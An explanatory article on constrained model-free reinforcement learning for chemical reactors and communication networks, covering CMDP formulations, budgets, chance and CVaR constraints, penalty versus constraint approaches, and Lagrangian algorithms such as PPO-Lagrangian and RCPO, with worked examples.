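# Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Control and Communication Networks

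## What constrained reinforcement learning is and where it is used

Constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible while keeping one or more separately measured quantities, called costs, within stated limits. On a process plant, the reward might be yield and the cost the number of minutes above a temperature limit. On a communication network, the reward might be the amount of data delivered and the cost the number of late packets. Reinforcement learning in general has many industrial uses. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists chemical processes, energy management, smart grids and communication networks among them, but adds that most of the applications were simulations that did not consider safety. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning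 Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) still found a persistent gap between success in simulation and use in industry. One reason is that a standard algorithm does not guarantee that a plant stays inside its operating limits, either while it learns or afterwards.

### One reactor, one heater

In a chemical reactor whose heater a controller adjusts once a minute, the state $s$ consists of the temperature and the product concentration, and the action $a$ is the heater setting. Because the feed varies, the same action in the same state can lead to different states a minute later, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$. Bloor and colleagues use a coarse version of such a reactor, in which high coolant flow lowers a medium temperature to low with probability 0.9 and leaves it at medium with probability 0.1.

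This description assumes the Markov property, which means that the current state contains all the past information that affects the next one. A heater with a long lag violates this assumption because the temperature in the next minute depends on settings from several minutes earlier. The usual fix is to include recent history in the state, as Ma and colleagues did for a polymerisation reactor.

Each minute also brings a reward, $r$, a number such as the value of the product made minus the price of the energy. Process engineers often reverse the sign and minimise a cost, but the literature on constrained learning mostly uses "cost" for the signal that measures violations. The policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, maps what the controller observes to a setting, or to probabilities of settings, and in current work it is usually a neural network. A discount factor, $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much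 later rewards count. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward one hour ahead has a weight of $0.99^{60}$, about 0.55. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the weight is less than 0.002, so a controller trained this way has almost no incentive to avoid trouble that takes an hour to develop.

The value function gives the discounted reward that a policy can expect from a given state onward:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

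Nobody knows this function in advance, so many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate it. The critic learns by comparing its estimate for each state with the reward that follows and its estimate for the next state. Suppose it estimates the value of the present state as 50, the next minute yields a reward of 1, and it estimates the value of the new state as 52. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the reward and the new estimate imply a value of $1 + 0.99 \times 52 = 52.48$ for the earlier state. The difference of 2.48 is the temporal-difference error. Because it is positive, the algorithm raises its estimate for the earlier state. The error also suggests that the last heater setting was better than the policy's average choice.

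A policy gradient turns that kind of evidence into a better policy. If $\theta$ stands for the weights of the policy network, $J$ for the expected discounted reward and $G_t$ for the discounted reward collected from minute $t$ onward, the standard expression is

$$\nabla_{\theta} J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \nabla_{\theta} \log \pi_{\theta}(a_t \mid s_t)\, G_t\Big].$$

A step along this gradient shifts the weights to make settings followed by high reward more probable. Estimates of the gradient are noisy because a lucky batch of feed makes every setting in the run look good. Actor-critic methods reduce the noise by replacing $G_t$ with the critic's estimate of how much better an action was than the average action in that state.

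### Learning without a model

The physics of the reactor does not appear in the gradient. The probability of a whole run is a product of the policy's probabilities and the reactor's transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the reactor's terms vanish on differentiation because they do not contain the policy's parameters $\theta$. The algorithm is "model-free" in the sense that it learns the policy from observed transitions, without a model that predicts the next state.

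Model-free methods appeal to engineers because accurate models can be hard to build and maintain. Bloor and colleagues describe model construction for batch processes as slow and expensive, and a model that fits the plant at first becomes less accurate as a catalyst loses activity. Communication networks pose a similar difficulty. In *Policy Learning with Constraints in Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Halev and Liu (2021) give the example of latency, which has no accurate closed-form formula because the system that produces it is too complex.

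But a model-free learner relies on samples, so until a transition takes the reactor past its temperature limit, it has no direct evidence of the consequences or of which settings lead there. Liu and colleagues conclude that without prior knowledge, such a learner will inevitably violate constraints. Learning will also be slow, since at one transition per minute, an algorithm that needed a million transitions would occupy the reactor for nearly two years.

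For both reasons, much "model-free" work starts in a simulator, which is itself a model. In a bioprocess study described by Bloor and colleagues, Petsagkourakis and colleagues trained a policy at length on an approximate model, then let it adapt to the true process from batch to batch. The learning rule was model-free, but the project still used a model so that the policy made its early mistakes in simulation.

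### The incumbents: PID and MPC

A learned controller competes with two established ones. The PID controller dominates regulatory control, the bottom layer of plant automation, which holds temperatures and flows at their targets. With $e_t$ for the gap between target and measurement, it sets

$$a_t = K_P\, e_t + K_I \sum_{k \le t} e_k + K_D\,(e_t - e_{t-1}).$$

The first term heats in proportion to the present gap. The second term, the sum, grows while any gap persists, which removes a steady offset. The last term reduces the heating when the gap is closing quickly. Engineers have to tune three numbers, which becomes hard when the process is complex or changes over time. They also have to impose any upper temperature limit separately, because none of the terms includes one.

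Model predictive control (MPC) includes limits as explicit inequalities in its optimisation. Every minute, the controller uses a model to predict, say, the next half hour under a candidate sequence of heater settings. It searches for the best sequence whose predicted temperatures all stay below the limit, applies the first setting, and repeats the process a minute later from the new measurement. Bloor and colleagues call this explicit handling of limits a major advantage, one that reinforcement learning has difficulty matching. However, if the model is wrong, a plan predicted to respect the limit may break it in the vessel. Strongly nonlinear models or on-off decisions can also make the search too slow to finish in time, whereas a trained reinforcement learning policy needs only a pass through a network to choose an action.

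In the bioprocess study, the learned policy outperformed a nonlinear MPC in three cases and needed far less computation during operation. Bloor and colleagues attribute this to the policy's better handling of uncertainty and model error, so its advantage would probably shrink where engineers have a good model. They expect learning to augment classical control more than replace it. For well-understood plants, they suggest that a learned policy set economic targets while proven lower-level controllers maintain stability. They think model-free control is strongest where first-principles models are deficient.

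### The constrained Markov decision process

The reactor as described so far is a Markov decision process (MDP): states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward, a discount factor and a distribution $\rho$ of starting states. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds $m$ cost functions and a budget for each:

$$\big(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, r, \{c_i\}_{i=1}^{m}, \{d_i\}_{i=1}^{m}, \rho, \gamma\big).$$

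The problem, essentially as Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) state it in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d_i, \quad i = 1,\dots,m.$$

The goal is to find the policy with the greatest expected discounted reward among those whose expected discounted cost is within budget for every one of the $m$ costs. With a budget, the engineer can directly specify how much overheating is acceptable in a reactor. If the engineer instead subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the reactor overheated, they would have to guess how large a penalty would produce an acceptable amount of overheating.

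A constraint on expected cost limits the average over runs, so a single run can exceed the budget. Suppose the cost is 1 for each minute above 200 °C and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma = 0.99$. A run spent entirely above 200 °C has a discounted cost of 100, so a budget of 1 allows roughly one such minute in a hundred. The budget is also met if 99 runs never exceed 200 °C and one is above it throughout, since the average cost is still 1. Discounting loosens the constraint further, because a minute above the limit ten hours into a run has about 0.0024 times the weight of one at the start. Bloor and colleagues accordingly judge constraints in expectation insufficient for most engineering systems. Stricter versions limit the cost at every step or bound the probability of a violation.

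Limits also change the form of the best policy. For example, a controller might choose each minute between a hot setting that earns 10 and uses 1 unit of a budget, and a cool setting that earns 6 and uses none. If the budget allows an average of 0.5 units a minute, always running hot exceeds it and always running cool leaves it unused. Choosing between the settings with equal probability each minute earns 8 on average and uses exactly the budget. The best stationary policy is therefore random, whereas an ordinary MDP never requires a random policy.

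### On-policy and off-policy algorithms

Most algorithms for CMDPs adapt general-purpose ones, which differ in the data they can use. An on-policy algorithm learns only from transitions produced by the current policy and discards them after an update. An off-policy algorithm can also learn from transitions produced by earlier policies or an entirely different controller. Reusing data is a large advantage when every sample takes a minute of plant time. On-policy data are useful for checking a budget because the constraint limits the cost of the current policy, which fresh runs measure directly. With old data, a critic has to estimate that cost.

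Three general-purpose algorithms recur in this literature.

- Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) is an on-policy actor-critic method that bounds how far one update may move the policy from the previous one. The bound protects the learning process from destabilising jumps and has nothing to do with limits on the plant.
- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also on-policy, pursues the same end with simpler arithmetic. It clips the training objective so that an update gains nothing from changing an action's probability by more than a set ratio.
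- Soft actor-critic (SAC) is off-policy and keeps past transitions in a memory for repeated use. It adds a bonus for randomness in the policy's choices, which encourages exploration.

### From Altman's theory to the recent surveys

Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) established, as Kushwaha and colleagues summarise it, that a finite CMDP has an optimal policy that does not change with time, though it may have to randomise. Such a policy can be found by solving for $x(s,a)$, the discounted frequency with which the policy visits state $s$ and takes action $a$. Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in $x$, so the problem becomes a linear program. Solving it requires known transition probabilities and a modest number of states, which rules out most plants.

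In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) aimed to give a scattered field its first taxonomy. They separated methods that change what the learner optimises from methods that change how it explores, such as through demonstrations or a teacher's advice. They divided the first group into constrained criteria, worst-case criteria, risk-sensitive criteria and other criteria. An example they take from Heger shows why one might not want to optimise the average return alone. Apart from a term common to both policies, one has an expected return of 311 but a worst outcome of 44, while the other has an expected return of 310 and a worst outcome of 310.

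By 2021 there was enough work on constrained reinforcement learning for a separate survey. Liu and colleagues covered only model-free methods and sorted them by whether the limit applies to an accumulated cost or to every step. Gu and colleagues wrote a broader survey organized around five questions about policies, data requirements, applications, benchmarks and open challenges. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, objected that earlier surveys classified methods, although practitioners must first decide how to write the constraint. They catalogued seven formulations and proved which of them can replace others. Bloor and colleagues then organized the algorithm families around the needs of process engineers, and Kushwaha and colleagues, in a survey first posted in 2025, extended the CMDP account to several learners acting at once.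 Kushwaha and colleagues regard the constrained criterion, which was listed as one of several in 2015, as the field's prevalent formalism.

### Safe in training, safe in use

García and Fernández defined safe reinforcement learning as learning that respects safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". For example, a controller may have to keep a reactor below 200 °C while it is still learning, once the finished policy is running, or both.

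Liu and colleagues report that algorithms for cumulative constraints often violate them during training but still end with a policy that complies. Methods can mostly avoid violations throughout if a formula can check the limit before each action, as with a maximum heater power. When it is unknown how an action affects the quantity being limited, the only method they found that prevented violations during training was having a person watch and block actions, which does not scale to complex systems. Bloor and colleagues find that process plants typically need limits to hold at every step, both during and after training, whereas standard constrained methods mainly offer compliance on average after training.

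Satisfying the constraints during training matters more when the training takes place on real equipment. Overheating a simulated reactor wastes computer time, but overheating a real one may ruin the batch or the vessel. A policy that satisfies the constraints in simulation may still violate them on the real reactor, because the real feed and heater may behave differently. Compliance during training is measured by the total constraint cost over every training step, while compliance after training is measured by the finished policy's expected constraint cost on the system it will control.

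## Writing plant limits and service guarantees as constraints

To turn an operating rule such as "the reactor may be above 200 °C in at most 1% of minutes" into a CMDP constraint, an engineer has to choose a cost signal, a budget, and what must stay within the budget. This could be the average over many runs, the total in nearly every run, the average of the worst runs, or each minute separately. A policy that complies under one of these choices can fail under another.

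### Limits the controller can check before acting

*Policy Learning with Constraints in Model-free Reinforcement Learning* separates explicit limits from implicit ones. An explicit limit has a formula that the controller can evaluate for a proposed action. For example, a scheduler with 100 MHz of bandwidth can add up a proposed allocation and reject it before transmitting if the total is too high. Implicit limits, such as those on latency or reactor temperature, have no such formula, so the learner can detect a violation only from the action's effects.

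Explicit limits rarely need a budget because the engineer can remove the forbidden actions from the controller's choices. Budgets are mainly for implicit limits, where the controller cannot predict with certainty whether an action will cause a violation.

### From an engineering rule to a budget

For the reactor, let the cost $c(s_t,a_t)$ be the fraction of minute $t$ that it spends above 200 °C. On a plant or network that runs without a natural end, the 1% rule becomes a constraint on the long-run average cost:

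$$\lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d, \qquad d = 0.01.$$

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) also constrains long-run averages, but uses rewards that must stay above a floor. A long-run average gives no weight to any finite period, so a week of overheating at start-up would not count. For a 480-minute batch, the engineer can instead limit the expected total overheating time, and a 1% limit allows $0.01 \times 480 = 4.8$ minutes.

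Most algorithms use the discounted expected cost from the definition of a CMDP. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis et al., 2021) converts a permitted rate into a discounted budget by multiplying it by the sum of the weights $\gamma^t$. For an endless run with $\gamma = 0.99$, the weights sum to $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, so the 1% rule gives a budget of $0.01 \times 100 = 1.0$. For a 480-minute run, the weights sum to 99.2 and the budget is 0.99.

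The conversion is accurate only if violations are equally likely throughout the run. Four minutes of overheating at the start of a batch comply with the 4.8-minute rule but have a discounted cost of 3.9, about four times the budget. A policy that stays cool for 400 minutes and then overheats for the last 80 meets the discounted budget, although it exceeds the limit for a sixth of the batch. Roy and colleagues avoid this by weighting every time step equally when they measure the cost, and they use a discount only in the critic that estimates it.

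If a cost only counts violations, its budget is a violation rate, which an engineer can interpret directly. Sensible budgets for other costs are harder to guess. Roy and colleagues describe an earlier study in which researchers first trained an unconstrained policy to see what costs were typical, then chose their thresholds. But counting violations ignores severity, since a minute at 201 °C counts the same as a minute at 240 °C. An engineer who cares about the difference can count degree-minutes, or add a second cost with a smaller budget for time above 220 °C.

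Service guarantees need care because they often limit a ratio. Suppose an SLA allows at most 1% of packets to be late. If the cost is the fraction of late packets in each time slot, a quiet slot with two packets counts as much as a busy one with two thousand. Setting the cost to the number of late packets minus 0.01 times the number sent, with a long-run budget of 0, gives each packet the same weight.

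### Limits on bad runs and single steps

A chance constraint limits how often a run may go badly. If $C$ is the total undiscounted cost of a run, $\eta$ a threshold and $\delta$ the tolerated probability, it has the form

$$\Pr_{\pi}(C > \eta) \le \delta.$$

With $\eta = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the reactor may be above its limit for more than ten minutes in at most 5% of batches. Bloor and colleagues instead require the state to be within limits at each time step with probability at least $1-\delta_t$. The two versions differ greatly over a long batch. If each minute independently had a 1% chance of a violation, only 0.8% of 480-minute batches would have none. Setting $\delta_t = 0.05/480$ for each minute, about one in 10,000, is enough to ensure that at most 5% of batches contain any violation.

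Conditional value at risk (CVaR) also takes account of how bad the bad runs are. For a worst fraction $\beta$ of runs, the constraint is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\beta}(C) = \min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\max(0,\, C-\nu)\big]\Big\} \le d.$$

The minimising $\nu$ is the value at risk, the cost that separates the worst fraction of outcomes from the rest. The second term adds the average excess above it. In inventory studies that Bloor and colleagues review, policies trained with a CVaR constraint did much better in the worst cases than policies trained on expected profit alone, often with only a small drop in average performance.

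Kushwaha and colleagues point out that CVaR often does not fit the linear structure of a CMDP. Expected cost is a sum over visits to states, regardless of which run each visit belongs to, but CVaR depends on how those visits are grouped into runs. Conventions for specifying CVaR also differ. Bloor and colleagues write the worst tenth of runs as $\alpha = 0.9$, while Kushwaha and colleagues write it as 10%, so an engineer who confused the two would average over the worst nine tenths of runs instead.

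The strictest form is the per-step constraint,

$$c(s_t,a_t) \le d \quad \text{for every } t, \text{ with probability } 1,$$

where $c$ might now be the temperature itself and $d$ 200 °C. Kushwaha and colleagues give the examples of a pressure limit in a chemical plant, where a single excursion may cause an explosion, and voltage on a power grid, which has to remain between a minimum and a maximum.

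### Two policies with the same average

Suppose policy A leaves the reactor above its limit for 4.8 minutes in every batch, while policy B leaves it above the limit for 48 minutes in one batch out of ten and never in the other nine. Under both policies, the time above the limit is equally likely to fall at any point in the batch.

| Constraint | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 4.8 minutes a batch | 4.8: meets it | 4.8: meets it |
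| Discounted expected cost at most 0.99 | 0.99: meets it | 0.99: meets it |
| Long-run average cost at most 0.01 | 0.01: meets it | 0.01: meets it |
| More than 10 minutes in at most 5% of batches | 0%: meets it | 10%: fails |
| Any time above the limit in at most 10% of batches | 100%: fails | 10%: meets it |
| CVaR of the worst tenth at most 10 minutes | 4.8: meets it | 48: fails |
| Never above the limit | Fails | Fails |

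A constraint on the average cannot distinguish the two. The chance constraint with a ten-minute threshold rejects B at a 5% tolerance but would accept it at 10%. At 10%, B would pass even if its bad batch were above the limit for all 480 minutes, because a chance constraint does not measure how far the cost exceeds the threshold. The longer violation would raise B's CVaR from 48 to 480 minutes.

If the threshold is zero, the order reverses and A fails. Which policy is worse therefore depends on how long an excursion must last to cause damage. If a brief excursion ruins the product, A spoils every batch and B only a tenth of them. If the vessel can withstand five minutes but not 48, A is harmless and B is dangerous.

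Constraints on rare events are also harder to check. If B is tested on ten batches, there is a 35% chance that none of them will be bad, and the test will show no sign of B's problem.

### Why a penalty in the reward is not a constraint

An engineer can replace the constraint with a fixed penalty, subtracted from the reward for each unit of cost. The heater described earlier earned 10 with one unit of cost when hot, and 6 with no cost when cool. Its best policy within the budget of 0.5 units a minute was to use each setting half the time. If the penalty is below 4 per unit, the learner always runs hot and exceeds the budget. If it is above 4, the learner always runs cool and leaves the budget unused. At exactly 4, both settings earn 6 after the penalty, so every mixture scores the same and the reward does not favor the right one.

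The penalty also depends on the product's price. If both earnings double, the break-even penalty rises to 8, and a penalty of 5, which used to keep the heater cool, would now keep it always hot. A limit of 0.5 units a minute would not need to change.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues construct a similar case with three regions. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of the two outer regions and as much of the rest as possible in the centre, which it must cross to get from one outer region to the other. Choosing at random between the two permitted moves gives each region a third of the time, which is optimal. No fixed weights on the regions lead a learner to this policy. If an outer region has the largest weight, the agent stays there permanently. If the centre has the largest weight, the agent returns to it every second step, leaving only half its time for the two outer regions.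 If the weights are equal, every policy is equally good.

When the policy may randomise, ties of this kind are the main difficulty, because any mixture of two achievable results is also achievable. When mixtures are not achievable, a fixed penalty can miss the solution whatever its weight. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives the example of minimising $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ below some $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The answer is $x = \arcsin \epsilon$. Minimising $\cos x + k \sin x$ instead gives $\pi/2$ for every weight $k$ below 1, which breaks the limit, and 0 for every weight above 1, which satisfies the limit but gives the worst possible objective. Controllers that always choose the same action in a given state can have this problem.

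Even where a suitable penalty exists, finding it takes a lot of computation. Roy and colleagues trained an agent to reach a goal in a video-game arena while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty sizes for each requirement, and each trial was a full training run of three million steps. All seven penalties satisfied the marker requirement when it was the only one. With the marker and lava requirements together, two of 49 combinations gave a policy that complied and performed well, and with all three requirements, none of 343 did.

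An exhaustive grid search overstates how many training runs it takes to tune a penalty weight, since an engineer would use earlier runs to choose the next value. But even with a more efficient search, Ramirez and colleagues needed seven training runs to find the penalty weight that would leave half of a neural network's weights at zero, whereas a constrained method needs one. Constrained methods avoid much of the search by adjusting the penalty weight during training, though they have their own tuning problems.

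These objections concern a fixed penalty per unit of cost. A penalty can do more if the policy also observes how much cost has accumulated. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds that total to the state and penalises runs that exceed their budgets. Its theorems show that with a large enough penalty, every optimal policy of the modified problem meets the original expected-cost limits, and that other penalty settings reproduce a CVaR constraint. In 2022, Sootla and colleagues had already used this approach with an infinite penalty on any breach. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) replaces the infinite penalty with a bounded one to prove limits on both the reward lost and the violations incurred during learning.

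Ramirez and colleagues accept that ordinary penalties suit soft preferences. For example, an engineer may want less valve wear without having a maximum in mind, so there is no budget to enforce.

### Converting one form into another

An engineer may want one form of constraint but have software for another. Wachi and colleagues call one form transformable into another if every constraint in the first form can be replaced by one in the second that exactly the same policies satisfy. If only some of those policies satisfy the replacement, and no others do, they call it a conservative approximation.

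| Original constraint | Replacement | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Expected time in unsafe states | Expected total cost | Cost of 1 for each step in an unsafe state |
| Expected total cost | Expected cost at each step | Threshold is the expected remaining budget |
| Probability of ever entering an unsafe state | Expected number of unsafe steps (conservative) | The probability is never larger than the expected number |
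| Total cost within budget in every run | Varying per-step limit in every run | Threshold is the remaining budget |
| Constant per-step limit in every run | Varying per-step limit in every run | Threshold stays constant |

The remaining budget starts at $\eta_0 = d$ and changes according to $\eta_{t+1} = (\eta_t - c_t)/\gamma$. Without discounting, a batch that started with 4.8 minutes and has used 3 has 1.8 left. If costs cannot be negative, the total stays within budget exactly when no step's cost exceeds the budget remaining at that step. The packet cost above can be negative, so a network could exceed its remaining budget in one minute and recover in the next.

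Wachi and colleagues conclude that per-step limits with varying thresholds are the most general form for both constraints on expectations and constraints that must hold in every run. For expectations, the result is less useful in practice because each threshold is the expected remaining budget under a given policy, which an engineer cannot specify before knowing the policy. For limits that must hold in every run, the controller can calculate the remaining budget as it goes, but must include it in its state.

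The conservative approximation can be very loose. Policy B has a 10% chance of any violation in a batch but an expected 4.8 unsafe minutes, which is 48 times the probability of 0.1. An engineer who limited expected unsafe minutes to 0.1, in order to keep violations to at most 10% of batches, would reject B even though it meets the 10% limit. The approximation becomes exact when a violation ends the run, as with a blackout or a burst vessel. Kushwaha and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to entering such a failure state, which can happen only once, so the expected undiscounted cost equals the probability of failure. Discounting would break this equality, because at $\gamma = 0.99$ a failure after 300 minutes would add only 0.05 to the cost.

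A similar technique converts the ten-minute chance constraint exactly. If the state records the minutes used so far, the engineer can assign a cost of 1 at the end of any batch that used more than ten minutes and set the budget to 0.05. CVaR is not among the seven forms that Wachi and colleagues relate. They note that the widely used open-source packages mostly implement limits on total cost, either in expectation or in every run, so the available software may determine which form the engineer uses.

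### Who sets the budget

Some budgets are set outside the project, such as a vessel's pressure rating, a permit's emissions cap or the delay specified in an SLA. The documents that set these limits often omit the tolerated frequency of violations, so someone has to choose it. Wachi and colleagues expect stricter forms of constraint to reduce reward, so plant managers or network operators should see the tradeoff. Basing the threshold on an unconstrained policy's behavior, as in the study that Roy and colleagues describe, may suit a benchmark, but on a plant it would tie the limit to that behavior rather than to what the equipment can withstand.

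Ramirez and colleagues also argue that stated limits help accountability, because others can check and dispute them, and any relaxation is visible. Lowering a penalty also relaxes the requirement, but it can look like routine tuning.

### When no policy meets every limit

If two customers have contracts for 60 and 50 Mbit/s on a link that carries 100, no scheduler can deliver both rates at once. An engineer can find this conflict by adding up the limits if they are explicit, but if they are implicit, it may stay hidden until training fails. Most of the theory assumes that the constraints don't conflict. Kushwaha and colleagues assume that at least one policy satisfies all the constraints. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a guarantee that requires a policy that satisfies them all with some margin.

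Roy and colleagues tested what happens when a constraint cannot be met. For 7.5 million steps, they required their agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible, and then replaced this with an achievable requirement for another 2.5 million. In the standard adaptive method, the weight on the violated constraint kept growing until the critic's errors diverged and performance collapsed. Learning stayed stable when they limited the weights to shares of a fixed total.

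An agent can learn a useless policy even when its limits are achievable together. When Roy and colleagues imposed five requirements at once, the agent met them all but never learned to reach its goal. They solved this by adding a constraint that the agent succeed in 99% of episodes. Similarly, a reactor controller could avoid overheating by leaving the heater off, which a plant could prevent by adding a minimum output as a constraint.

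One practical way to test whether limits conflict is to train a policy only to reduce the largest excess over any budget, ignoring the reward. If the excess stays above zero, the limits probably conflict, although the learner may just have failed to find a compliant policy. Someone then has to decide which limit to relax, preferably by following an order of priority agreed before training. Limits that are compatible in the simulator may conflict later if the plant changes.

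### Inferring limits from operators' behaviour

Some limits exist only in operators' habits. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to recover them from records of expert operation by looking for constraints that would explain why the expert passed up available reward. If operators could increase the yield by running at 195 °C but never exceed 185 °C, a limit near 185 °C is one explanation. They may instead be keeping a margin below a limit of 200 °C, or avoiding some cost that the assumed reward omits, and the records alone may not be enough to distinguish these cases. Records without violations also don't establish what violation rate is tolerable, because an operation that breaks a limit in 5% of its batches still has an 8% chance of producing 50 clean ones in a row.

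Bloor and colleagues describe a related study in which Anandan and colleagues inferred an operating policy for a crystallisation process from an expert MPC scheme. Such a policy can reproduce good decisions, but it does not separate the expert's limits from the expert's preferences, so an engineer could not check a limit on its own or reuse it when the product price changes. When the data cannot show whether an inferred limit is a real limit or a preference, showing it to operators and asking where it comes from may settle the question.

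## Lagrangian methods, which learn a price for violations

Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty for violations during training, so the engineer doesn't have to guess the right size in advance. The penalty weight rises while the policy exceeds the constraint limit and falls while the policy is below it. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes this as perhaps the most commonly used approach in constrained reinforcement learning. Its main weakness is that the weight often changes too late, so training swings between policies that break the limit and policies that are too cautious.

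### From a budget to a price

Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected reward of a policy, $J_C(\pi)$ its expected cost and $d$ the budget. The Lagrangian combines them using a multiplier $\lambda$, the price of one unit of cost:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

For a policy within budget, $L$ is smallest at $\lambda = 0$, which leaves the reward unchanged. If the policy is over budget, raising $\lambda$ lowers $L$ without limit. Finding the policy that maximises this minimum over $\lambda$ is therefore the same as solving the constrained problem.

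The dual problem reverses the order:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_{\pi}\; L(\pi,\lambda).$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, the inner maximisation is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward $r - \lambda c$. The outer problem involves one number per constraint, and the slope of $L$ with respect to that number is $d - J_C(\pi)$. Gradient descent on $\lambda$ gives the update

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\big),$$

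where $\eta$ is a step size. Algorithms that alternate between improving the policy and updating the multiplier are called primal-dual methods.

Suppose a network scheduler chooses in each time slot between a fast setting, with reward 10 and cost 1, and a slow setting, with reward 4 and cost 0. The budget limits the average cost to 0.5. Choosing fast with probability $p$ gives an average reward of $4 + 6p$ and an average cost of $p$, so the best policy within the budget uses each setting half the time and has an average reward of 7.

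With multiplier $\lambda$, the Lagrangian is $10 - 0.5\lambda$ for always fast and $4 + 0.5\lambda$ for always slow. Fast is better below $\lambda = 6$ and slow is better above it. The larger of the two values is smallest at $\lambda = 6$, where both equal 7. This critical multiplier is also the marginal value of the budget, so raising the budget from 0.5 to 0.6 would earn another 0.6 per slot.

### PPO-Lagrangian, SAC-Lagrangian and RCPO

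PPO-Lagrangian applies the two updates to a neural network. In the version that Stooke and colleagues use, each iteration runs as follows.

1. Run the current policy and record the reward and cost of every step.
2. Average the total cost of the runs to estimate $J_C$.
3. Raise or lower $\lambda$ according to the difference between that estimate and the budget.
4. Use a reward critic and a separate cost critic to estimate two advantages for each action, $A^R$ and $A^C$. These measure how much more reward and cost the action leads to than the policy's average action in that state.
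5. Weight reward against cost as in $(A^R - \lambda A^C)/(1+\lambda)$.
6. Take several clipped PPO steps on the resulting objective.
7. Fit both critics to the new data, discard the batch and start again.

If an action has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 0.5, the combined advantage is 0.75 at $\lambda = 1$, so the update makes the action more likely. At $\lambda = 6$ the combined advantage is $-0.14$, so the update makes the action less likely. Dividing by $1+\lambda$ keeps a large $\lambda$ from making policy updates too large. Stooke and colleagues also measure the undiscounted cost of each episode in step 2, which lets the engineer state the budget in ordinary units such as minutes per batch.

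SAC-Lagrangian uses the same multiplier rule with an off-policy learner. It trains a reward critic $Q_r$ and a cost critic $Q_c$ on stored transitions and adjusts the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q_r(s,a) - \lambda Q_c(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ sets the bonus for randomness. Because the stored costs come from older policies, the algorithm must either collect fresh runs for the multiplier update or rely on the cost critic, whose errors then affect the price. SAC commonly trains two reward critics and uses the lower estimate to avoid optimism. Taking the lower of two cost estimates would have the opposite effect and make the policy look safer than it is.

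Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian on five simulated robots with a cost limit of 25. SAC-Lagrangian finished with an average cost above the limit on three robots, and PPO-Lagrangian did so on one. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the average cost was 43.7 for SAC-Lagrangian and 18.7 for PPO-Lagrangian.

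Reward constrained policy optimisation (RCPO), which Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor introduced in 2018, subtracts $\lambda c$ from the reward and trains a single critic on the result. This requires one fewer network than training separate critics for reward and cost, but it makes the critic's estimates depend on $\lambda$. A state with an expected reward of 50 and an expected cost of 4 has a value of 46 at $\lambda = 1$ and 26 at $\lambda = 6$, so the critic has to relearn the value whenever $\lambda$ changes. With separate critics, the algorithm only has to recombine the estimates of 50 and 4 using the new $\lambda$.

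RCPO therefore updates the multiplier more slowly than the policy, as its convergence proof requires. Stooke and colleagues point out that many policies may violate the budget before such a slow penalty takes full effect.

### Why the best policy may have to randomise

The linear program behind Altman's result on finite CMDPs explains why the scheduler needs a mixture. In terms of the discounted visit frequencies $x(s,a)$, the program is

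$$\max_{x \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_{a} x(s',a) = \rho(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x(s,a) \;\text{ for every } s', \qquad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, c(s,a) \le d.$$

The equalities require the visits to each state to equal the starts there plus the transitions into it. Dividing $x(s,a)$ by the sum of $x$ over all actions in state $s$ recovers the policy.

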